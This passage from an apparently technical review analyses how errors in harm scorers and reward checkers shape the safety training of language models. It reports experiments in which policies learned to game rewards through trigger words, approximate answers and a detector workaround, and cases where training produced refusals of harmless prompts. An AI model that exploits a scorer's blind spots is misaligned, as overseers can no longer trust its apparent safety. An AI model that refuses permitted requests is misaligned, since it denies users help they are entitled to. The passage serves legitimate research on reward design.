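Recall can be very uneven. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reports results by category for Meta's harm classifier Llama Guard 4. On sex-related crimes, the classifier had 73.3% accuracy but 12.1% recall. The category's baseline accuracy was 72.5%, apparently what a scorer would get by calling every response safe. Qwen3Guard did much better, with recall of 89.0% overall and more than 80% in every category. But because the samples were small, the lower ends of the intervals were between 67% and 73% for four categories, including violent crimes.

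Overall recall can hide a weak category, even on a balanced test set. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems that screen the inputs or outputs of language models. Their output test set contains 100 harmful examples from each of ten categories, and the best systems on content moderation detected 93–96% of harm. On such a set, a scorer could reach 93% while catching only 30% of one category if it caught everything in the other nine.

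Measuring recall separately for each category is therefore the minimum. It may not be enough, because a policy's harmful outputs could get past the scorer through a format, a tone or a way of framing the answer that occurs across all ten of the benchmark's categories.

### Whether rare misses matter

There is a serious objection to the worked example. Training learns from what the policy writes, so a kind of output that the policy hardly ever writes should hardly affect it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this in a simplified policy that gives each output *y* a logit, a number that a softmax function converts into a probability. If the outputs have nothing in common with one another, and their feature vectors have length 1, each logit changes at the rate

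d logit(*y*)/d*time* = π(*y*) · *A*(*y*)

Here *A*(*y*), the advantage, is the expected reward for *y* minus the average reward, which is 0.78 at the start of the worked example. The missed kind of harmful output has a larger advantage than harmless answers, 0.22 against 0.17. But harmless answers are 80 times as common, so their logit rises by 0.136 per unit of time, while that of the missed kind rises by only 0.002. The missed kind therefore becomes rarer relative to harmless answers, despite its higher reward.

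The table follows the same equation further, treating each kind as a single output.

| Usually caught kind, share of outputs | Never caught kind, share of outputs | Never caught kind, share of all harm | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.57% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.26% | 21% | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 47% | 0.50 |

Both kinds of harm become rarer, but the caught kind does so faster. Average recall falls to 0.50, although the scorer has not changed, because a larger share of the remaining harm is of the kind it misses. The missed kind starts to grow relative to harmless answers only when the caught kind falls below about 0.003% of outputs, which would take far longer than an ordinary run. So in this simple model the objection largely holds, and training is very unlikely to reach the disastrous endpoint of the KL calculation.

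Shang and colleagues prove a more general guarantee, their Proposition 2. Let *Z* be the set of outputs on which the scorer's reward is wrong, Δ the largest error on that set, and *B* the length of the longest feature vector. Train one policy on the faulty reward and another on the true one, from the same starting point, for time *T*. If the starting policy's total probability of writing anything in *Z* satisfies

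π₀(*Z*) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10*B*²*T*))

then the two policies stay within ε of each other throughout. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. The proof rests on the same fact as the worked example, that a softmax policy scales each output's contribution to the gradient by its probability. It holds even when training uses exact gradients, so the guarantee does not depend on the luck of never sampling a rare output.

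The guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on. With Δ and *B* equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, it covers scorer errors that start with a probability of at most about one in a million if training lasts one unit of time, and about one in 24 billion if it lasts two. In the simple softmax model, a scorer with a *J* of 0.85 needs about 60 units to cut the harm rate from 20% to 1%. For a run that long, the errors would have to start with a probability below 10⁻²⁶⁰. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so errors that exceed it won't necessarily take over. But it offers no practical assurance for a run long enough to teach the policy anything. The proposition also assumes a single prompt and a policy far simpler than a language model.

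Training cannot directly reinforce a kind of output that the policy never writes. Each run by Lee and colleagues produced 76,800 outputs. A kind of harm that appears once in a million outputs would have had about a 7% chance of appearing in a run, while one that makes up 1% of outputs would have appeared about 770 times.

It can still reinforce it indirectly, because real outputs do have things in common. In the full equation of Shang and colleagues, the logit of *y* depends on every other output *z* as well:

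d logit(*y*)/d*time* = Σ π(*z*) · *A*(*z*) · ⟨φ(*z*), φ(*y*)⟩

where φ gives an output's feature vector and the angle brackets are an inner product, which measures similarity. When training reinforces common harmless answers, it also reinforces harmful answers that resemble them. A missed kind that looks much like an approved answer can therefore grow faster than its own frequency suggests.

A kind of harmful output that the scorer misses may also make up only 1% of all outputs but most of the answers to a few prompts. If the policy answers one prompt with the missed kind 60% of the time and harmlessly 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.98. The missed kind then has an advantage of +0.02 and harmless answers have −0.03, so training favours the missed kind from the first step.

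A missed harmful output can do damage even if it earns only part of the reward. Shang and colleagues prove that a bad output with a middling reward can stall training for arbitrarily long if the policy initially writes it far more often than the best output. With a graded scorer, a harmful answer that scores 0.4 for harm earns a reward of 0.6. On prompts where the policy nearly always complies, that may exceed the average reward and keep the policy writing such answers for a while.

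### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Experiments can show which misses a policy learns to use. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for problems that involve adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. A program can compute the right answers, so they could measure true accuracy at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four answers per problem. The table gives their results in harm-scoring terms, so a miss is a wrong answer that the checker passes. Accuracy is measured on new problems, with one attempt at each.

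| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random misses, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false alarms, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

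Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delayed training. Systematic false alarms did too, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repetitive English words, and both then kept improving.

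Systematic misses did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so there was little to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy also plateaued with the word "Certainly", but with "python" it collapsed, leaving both models far below their starting accuracy.

The two words have different effects because the models answered differently depending on which word was rewarded. When rewarded for "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When rewarded for "python", they wrote code and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that rarely gave the right number.

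To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *z*. They sample answers from the policy, score each with the true verdict, and average the true advantage *A*\* over the set *S*z of answers that contain the trigger:

*C*(*z*) = (1/|*S*z|) · Σ *A*\*(*y*), summed over the answers *y* in *S*z

The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. To test whether it predicts the outcome, the researchers chose three-token phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the base model's answers. They trained a separate model for each phrase, using a checker that passed any answer containing it. They used all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The following four examples show the pattern.

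| Phrase that always passes | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau whether or not they were common. Those associated with bad answers led to collapse if they were common and faded away if they were rarer. The model trained on "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt and never answering.

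*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports both factors in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. It keeps the reward fixed and varies how common a trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with good actions. Traits that correlate positively with the reward become more common, even though they aren't part of it, and traits that correlate negatively become less common. This correlation is with the reward used in training, whereas Egashira and colleagues use correlation with the true verdict.

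For a harm scorer, the sign of the conditional advantage depends on how the blind spot is defined. If the blind spot is a kind of harm, every output in it is harmful, so its conditional advantage is strongly negative (−2 at a harm rate of 20%). Based on the pattern in the table, that kind of harm should either fade or take over, depending on its starting frequency. If the blind spot is a style that harmless answers share, its conditional advantage can be positive. For example, a style in which only 10% of answers are harmful, against 20% overall, has a conditional advantage of +0.25. Training could spread that style without raising the harm rate, but the harmful answers written in it would still be rewarded.

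The "rare" phrases in this experiment still appeared in more than 5% of answers. It is somewhat reassuring that a kind of harm that starts at 1% of outputs is well below that. But four phrases on an arithmetic task are not enough evidence to establish a safe threshold, and the harm may be much more frequent on particular prompts than on average.

Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker with fewer misses can train a worse model. They halved the range of approximate answers that passed, accepting only those above the right value or only those below it. The checker passed fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the trained models were less accurate, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating, whereas the errors accepted on both sides had no consistent direction.

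Catching even some of the triggered answers helped a lot. When wrong answers containing "python" passed 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. When they passed half the time, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally. *J* for these answers was 0 when they always passed, 0.2 when 80% passed and 0.5 when half passed. This suggests that raising recall on a blind spot from 0% to 50% could help far more than catching the same number of extra harmful outputs across kinds of harm the scorer already handles well.

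Occasional use of a perfect checker was less reliable. Using it at one step in ten largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even so, the triggers usually remained, alongside correct reasoning.

These results held over three random seeds and, broadly, for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, a clear case of an unreachable miss. The same model collapsed under nearly every version of the checker that accepted approximate answers. Starting with a more capable model did not prevent this, because it could already produce near-misses easily.

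At the start, the arithmetic models solved only about a fifth of the problems, so an honest attempt earned about 0.2 on average, while a trigger earned 1. A policy trained against a harm scorer can usually earn close to the full reward by refusing, so it has much less to gain from a blind spot, unless the training also penalises refusals or rewards helpfulness on the same prompts.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

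Planted errors may be easier to exploit than natural ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Many wrong programs pass these tests. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on about 105 tests per problem, keeping everything else the same. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds of 400 steps and no KL penalty.

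On new problems, the models trained on the larger set of tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang audited these programs and found that about 48% were wrong, while most of the rest failed because of faults in the larger set.

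Two other model families also showed no growth after 800 training steps, although for one of them the test would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests.

These errors seemed common enough at the start of training for the policy to learn them. On some problems they earned most of the reward, and in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was faulty by the standard of the larger test set. The errors most likely did not spread because they had no common property, such as a word or format, that the policy could reuse across problems. Each problem's tests had their own gaps, and in the largest source of errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different.

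A miss is therefore probably reachable only if it occurs reasonably often at the start of training and has a property that works across prompts. The gaps can still be found before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The share that wrongly passed predicted where the wrong rewards would fall during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

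The result covers only small models and short problems, and the experiment could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 1.5 points. It is also less reassuring for harm than for code. If the share of outputs wrongly rewarded stays at its starting level while other errors fall, a coding model has merely stopped improving on those problems, but a model trained for safety would keep producing the harmful outputs the scorer misses while its developer saw the reward rise.

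### Training against real harm scorers

Lee and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence, because they trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harm scores and tracked the harmful outputs the scorer missed. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability for a fixed yes-or-no question. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, and the models earned reward for not refusing them.

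Before training, Jev was checked against human labels. An error counts as confident if Jev gives at least 93% probability to the wrong answer. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so the only confident errors a policy could exploit were misses. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29.

Other scorers missed many of the same harmful responses. At a comparable confidence threshold, the open classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard confidently missed 29 and 33 of the harmful responses, respectively. Llama-Guard-3 shared 15 of its misses with Jev, compared with about 3 if their errors were independent, and WildGuard shared 16. Adding a second scorer to the reward would therefore catch fewer of Jev's misses than the second scorer's recall suggests.

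During training, two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored the outputs without contributing to the reward. Lee and colleagues used these verdicts to calculate two quantities. The *share* of harm that passes is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful responses to harmful prompts. The *amount* is the number of confident misses divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts. The share can rise while the amount falls if training removes the harm that the scorer catches faster than the harm that it misses. Only a rise in the amount means that the policy is writing more harm that the scorer misses, which Lee and colleagues call escape.

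The table shows the amount for Llama in the first 50 steps and in steps 150–299, for two random seeds. The last column shows the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, at the end of training. This rate was 28.7% before training.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Amount passed, by Qwen3Guard | Amount passed, by gpt-oss | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% → 0.54%; 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44%; 1.12% → 0.72% | 4.0%; 15.3% |
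| Same, with a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.25% → 0.47%; 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41%; 0.84% → 0.45% | 1.7%; 3.3% |
| Jev's verdict, 0 or 1 | 2.41% → 3.93%; 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98%; 1.49% → 2.16% | 16.3%; 16.7% |
| Jev's probability, uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini | 1.58% → 2.59%; 1.65% → 2.27% | 1.03% → 1.11%; 0.92% → 1.19% | 2.3%; 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict, 0 or 1 | 1.67% → 2.71%; 2.17% → 2.60% | 1.03% → 1.17%; 1.41% → 1.29% | 6.0%; 7.7% |
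| WildGuard's probability | 0.27% → 0.21%; 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01%; 1.18% → 1.54% | 4.0%; 6.3% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harmful output that passed the scorer fell in all 11 runs across both policies when judged by Qwen3Guard, significantly in seven of them. It fell in 10 of the 11 when judged by gpt-oss. But the share of harmful outputs that passed rose in most runs. In the first Llama run, the harm rate on harmful prompts fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, while the share that passed rose from 14% to 18%. In the second, the harm rate fell from 13.9% to 4.0% and the share rose from 12.5% to 32%.

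The softmax calculation predicts this pattern for a blind spot that starts out rare. The pattern is good evidence that optimising against a scorer with known misses need not move harm into them. It also means that the scorer's recall on the policy's own outputs fell during a run that was going well, so a figure measured before training would have been too high by the end.

Using a verdict instead of a probability reversed the result. When Jev's score was converted to a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points as measured with Qwen3Guard, both significant increases. This may be because a verdict gives a borderline answer the same reward as a clearly harmless one. The HarmBench success rate still fell by more than 40%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have accepted this reward. When Lee and colleagues later split the prompts by subject,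 the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points. This would be expected if a blind spot covers a particular kind of harm, but the gpt-oss results did not confirm it.

With WildGuard as the scorer, the reference judges disagreed on how the amount of harmful output it missed changed. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount barely changed. By gpt-oss's labels, it rose in both seeds and doubled in one, the only significant rise. Most of the responses behind that increase combined a refusal with the requested content. Of 310 such responses late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. If gpt-oss's labels are correct, the policy learned to produce harmful responses that both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard tend to miss, and a developer using only Qwen3Guard as a reference would not have noticed. Nobody checked these responses by hand. Reference judges can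 also overestimate how much a scorer misses. In an audit of 200 outputs from two of the Jev runs, human labels confirmed only 13.3% of the confident passes that Qwen3Guard had flagged.

HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% with the helpfulness reward, which shows that a scorer that confidently misses 11% of harmful responses can still train a much safer model. But the figures are unstable. In the second run on Jev's probability alone, attack success was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. Lee and colleagues note that checkpoints within a run often differ more than reward conditions do. They used two seeds per condition, tested the 0-or-1 version of Jev only on Llama, and trained small adapters on 7–8-billion-parameter models for 300 steps.

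The study's design also gave policies little reward for exploiting the scorer's blind spots. A refusal on a harmful prompt earned nearly the full reward, and the helpfulness reward applied only to the other prompts. Each run used a prompt at most once, so a policy could not learn to exploit a miss specific to one prompt. Rewarding helpfulness on every prompt, including harmful ones, would increase the reward for harmful answers that the scorer misses, but the study did not test this.

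## Precision: harmless outputs the scorer penalises

Almost any harm scorer gives a refusal close to the full reward, so a policy has little to gain from harmful answers that the scorer misses. But if the scorer mistakenly flags some other harmless answers and never flags refusals, refusing becomes a more reliable way to earn reward than giving those answers. The usual measure of such mistakes is precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. However, precision falls during any successful training run, even if the scorer stays as good as it was.

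### Why successful training lowers precision

The scorer in the running example (recall 0.90, false-alarm rate 0.05) has a precision of 0.82 when 20% of outputs are harmful. If training cuts the harm rate to 2%, precision falls to 0.27, and at a harm rate of 0.2% it is 0.03. *J* is 0.85 throughout. The reason is clearest when precision is written as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (*t*/*f*) · *h*/(1 − *h*)

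The odds that a flag is correct are *t*/*f* times the odds that an output is harmful. The scorer determines only *t*/*f*, which is 18 here. Training is supposed to reduce the odds that an output is harmful, and halving them halves the odds that a flag is correct.

A developer who tracked precision would therefore worry about a run that was going well and might also miss a real problem. In the simple softmax model of a scorer with a blind spot, average recall falls to 0.50 by the time about 0.2% of outputs are harmful. Precision would then be about 2% instead of 3%, a difference that few audits could detect.

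High precision can mislead in the same way. LR-Guard, a harm scorer for prompts described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), has a precision of 99.0% on the WildJailbreak test set, although it flags 9.05% of harmless prompts. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so this error rate produces 19 false alarms against 1,934 correct flags. If 1% of the prompts were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%.

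### Uneven false alarms

False alarms do little damage if they fall evenly on all harmless outputs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards and 47.8 when the checker rejected an extra 10% of correct answers at random. Randomly passing 10% of wrong answers lowered the score further, to 46.8.

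False alarms are more serious when the scorer flags some kinds of harmless output more often than others. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. The policy can give a detailed, accurate answer or refuse, and both are harmless. The scorer flags the detailed answer 30% of the time and never flags the refusal. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the detailed answer earns 0.70 on average and the refusal earns 1.00.

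On this prompt, the scorer in effect detects detailed answers, with a recall of 0.30 and no false alarms. The equation that Rad and colleagues derived for harmful answers then describes how the detailed answers disappear, with 0.30 in place of *J*. If the policy starts by answering in detail 90% of the time, reducing that to 10% takes roughly three times as long as the same reduction in harmful answers would take with a perfect scorer. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the optimal policy refuses 99.5% of the time.

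This can be invisible in the overall false-alarm rate. If one in six harmless outputs is a detailed answer of this kind and the scorer never flags the rest, its false-alarm rate is 5%, the same as in the running example. A scorer that flagged 10% of all harmless outputs, refusals included, would have twice the false-alarm rate and make training somewhat slower and noisier, but it would give the policy no reason to refuse.

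Because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, the quantity to measure is the difference in false-alarm rate between harmless answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts matter much less. If the scorer flagged 30% of all responses to medication questions, whether they helped or refused, neither kind would gain an advantage over the other.

The comparison also needs to include answers that the policy has stopped writing. Rad and colleagues note that a scorer's error rates may drift as the policy changes. In the painkiller example, false alarms make up 27% of the policy's outputs at the start, but only 1.5% once detailed answers have fallen to 5% of outputs. A developer who measured false alarms only on current outputs would see a large improvement, even though the scorer hadn't changed and the policy had become less helpful.

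The arithmetic models trained by Egashira and colleagues lost little by giving up a format the checker rejected, because an arithmetic answer is just as correct in another format. But if a harm scorer penalises detail about medication, the policy may have to leave out the useful part of the answer to avoid the penalty.

A refusal is also unusually easy for a model to learn, since the same few words work on almost any prompt. It makes sense for scorers to pass refusals, and their training data can very strongly associate refusal with harmlessness. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for harm scorers, labels every refusal of a harmful prompt as harmless.

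### Falling precision and uneven errors in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). They used toxicity scorers to filter its training data, filter its outputs or steer its generation. None of these methods is reinforcement learning, but filtering the training data resembles training with a reward in that the scorer's errors affect what the model learns to write.

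The automatic scores fell to almost nothing, so Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge 300 continuations from each version of the model, deliberately including many with high scores. Among continuations that Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, had scored above 0.75, the raters considered fewer toxic as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these high scores were false alarms.

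Some of that decline is expected, because precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. But manual inspection also showed that a disproportionate number of the false alarms mentioned identity groups. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, with losses of 3.46 and 3.68 (lower is better). Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also created a gap in loss between text about female and male actors, which the original model had predicted equally well.

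Average measures of quality can miss this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε raises the loss per token on an *n*-token text by at most −ln(ε)/*n*. A filter that discarded 99% of texts about women would raise the loss per token on a 100-token text about women by at most 0.046, so the loss would look almost normal even though the model would hardly ever produce such a text.

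### Qwen3Guard as a reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the most direct test of how a harm scorer affects refusals when it supplies the whole reward. The Qwen team took its training prompts from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts where all eight were safe or all were unsafe. This left 13,700 samples for training with written-out reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

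The guard-only reward was Qwen3Guard's all-or-nothing safety verdict, under which an answer labelled "controversial" earned nothing. The hybrid reward added a second model, WorldPM, which scored helpfulness:

- if Qwen3Guard labelled the reasoning or the answer unsafe, the reward was the WorldPM score or −10, whichever was lower;
- if the answer was a refusal, it was the WorldPM score or −5, whichever was lower;
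- otherwise it was the WorldPM score.

The team measured safety with two other judges, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B, to avoid grading the policy with the scorer used to train it. They also used WildGuard to count refusals.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
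| No reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

Some of the refusals must have been inappropriate, even though most of the test prompts were harmful. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the guard-only model without reasoning complied with only about 75. Even if all of those were harmless, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. The same calculation for the model with reasoning gives at least half. The win rate in chat fell by only one or two points, so the model evidently still answered ordinary requests. The refusals were concentrated on prompts that resembled the harmful ones it had trained on.

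### Scorer error or missing objective

A perfect harm scorer would also have allowed this outcome, because the guard-only reward does not favour helpful safe answers over refusals. A policy that refuses everything earns 1 on every prompt, as does one that always gives the most helpful safe answer.

A scorer can allow refusals without encouraging them. In the idealised KL calculation, a perfect scorer removes the harmful answers and leaves the harmless ones in their original proportions. Before training without reasoning, 12.9% of responses were refusals and between 47.5% and 64.7% were safe, depending on the judge. If all refusals were safe, they made up between 20% and 27% of safe responses. The refusal rate would have risen to about that level if training had only removed the unsafe responses. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same mix of responses for every prompt, but the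 refusal rate after training was far higher, at 96.6%.

False alarms could account for much of the difference. Qwen3Guard probably flagged some safe, substantive answers to harmful prompts, and giving "controversial" answers no reward would have added more false alarms. Even a small difference in false-alarm rate can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. Training dynamics could also have caused the difference without any scoring error, because reinforcing a refusal on one prompt makes refusals more likely on similar prompts. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often Qwen3Guard flagged harmless substantive answers to the training prompts, compared with how often it flagged refusals.

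The hybrid runs suggest that the objective matters more in practice. They used the same scorer, presumably with much the same errors, and refusals ended up at 5% or 6%. However, the hybrid reward penalised every refusal, even when refusing was appropriate, so the policy had to produce safe answers that were not refusals. WildGuard rated about 98% of the answers safe, but Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe without reasoning and 83.4% with it.

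Qwen3-235B may have been too strict with answers that discussed a dangerous subject safely. But the hybrid reward also gave the policy a strong incentive to produce harmful answers that Qwen3Guard missed. Such an answer kept its full helpfulness score, while a refusal received at most −5. Under the guard-only reward, both would have scored the same. Human labels for the disputed answers would show which explanation is right.

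### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Models can learn to refuse too much even when every training label is correct. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, without a scorer, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic, such as "How to kill a python process". The two rates rose together during training.

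Lu and colleagues explain this by similarity between prompts. When a model trains on a refusal of prompt *x*, the probability that it refuses another prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to *K*(*x*′, *x*), which measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs respond to changes in the model's parameters. They found that *K* was high between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout training. The same effect lets a missed kind of harm become more common by resembling approved answers, but here the resemblance is between prompts.

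A harm scorer that correctly penalises harmful answers and passes refusals should therefore cause some over-refusal on similar prompts. The obvious remedy is to include harmless prompts in training and reward the model for answering them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the choice of harmless prompts matters a great deal. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training, using PPO and a rule-based reward that checked whether responses were harmful. In one run, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In the other, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful training prompts to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally.

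| Harmless training data | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals, JailbreakBench (harmless half) | Refusals, Koala | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Attack success, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 16.8% | 10% | 5.0% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| General instructions | 98.5% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Matched to the harmful prompts | 57.1% | 18% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 25.3% |

The first three columns show results for harmless prompts. With general instructions, the model refused nearly everything in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, but its refusal rate barely rose on Koala, a set of ordinary conversations. A developer who checked only ordinary conversations would have missed the problem. The matched data reduced over-refusal a lot, but the refusal rate was still very high at 57%, and harmful requests succeeded more often. Xue and colleagues detected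 refusals by keywords, so their figures are weak evidence of how good the answers were.

### Adding a reward for helpfulness

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case at OpenAI, involving a reward model trained on human judgments. The first policy trained on human safety labels refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set and achieved a perfect safety score. The reward model gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its safety data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

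The team fixed that reward model by adding bad refusals to the data. They also developed an alternative that scores refusals explicitly. Each prompt has a desired type of response: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a full answer. A language model acting as grader then estimates the probability that simple statements about the response are true, for instance that it refuses or that it judges the user. The total reward is

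*R*total = *R*helpful + Σ *w*ᵢ · φᵢ

where *R*helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φᵢ are features built from the grader's probabilities, and the *w*ᵢ are weights. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that an ideal response to each prompt scored higher than flawed ones. A refusal thus raises the reward on a prompt that calls for one and lowers it on a prompt that calls for an answer.

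In a blind comparison, researchers on the team labelled responses from three policies. The policy trained on human safety labels used the corrected reward model.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards recovered nearly all the helpfulness but lost a little safety. The safety figures are less certain than they look, because humans labeled only 70 prompts as calling for a firm refusal.

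An additional experiment by Mu and colleagues gives some of the best evidence that scorer error contributes to over-refusal. They kept the rules fixed and varied the size of the grader. Its accuracy on hand-labelled statements rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Over-refusal fell as the grader got bigger, while the safety of the trained policies stayed about the same. The weaker graders' mistakes caused mainly needless refusals, which a developer measuring only safety would have missed.

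OpenAI's later method, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe and which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little reward. A refusal that gives a reason and offers useful alternatives can earn more, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

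In the painkiller example, suppose the detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and the bare refusal 0.2. With the same false-alarm rates as before, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 for the detailed answer and 0.20 for the refusal. Refusing would get the higher average reward only if the scorer flagged the detailed answer more than about 78% of the time. A helpfulness term can therefore offset quite large differences in false-alarm rate, though how large depends on how the reward weighs harm against helpfulness.

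Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also means that missed harm can be rewarded more than a refusal. If the safety scorer misses a harmful answer with a helpfulness of 0.9, that answer gets a reward of 0.9, while a considerate refusal with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.5. A reward based only on harm would have given both 1. Including helpfulness therefore reduces the damage from false alarms, but the scorer needs higher recall.

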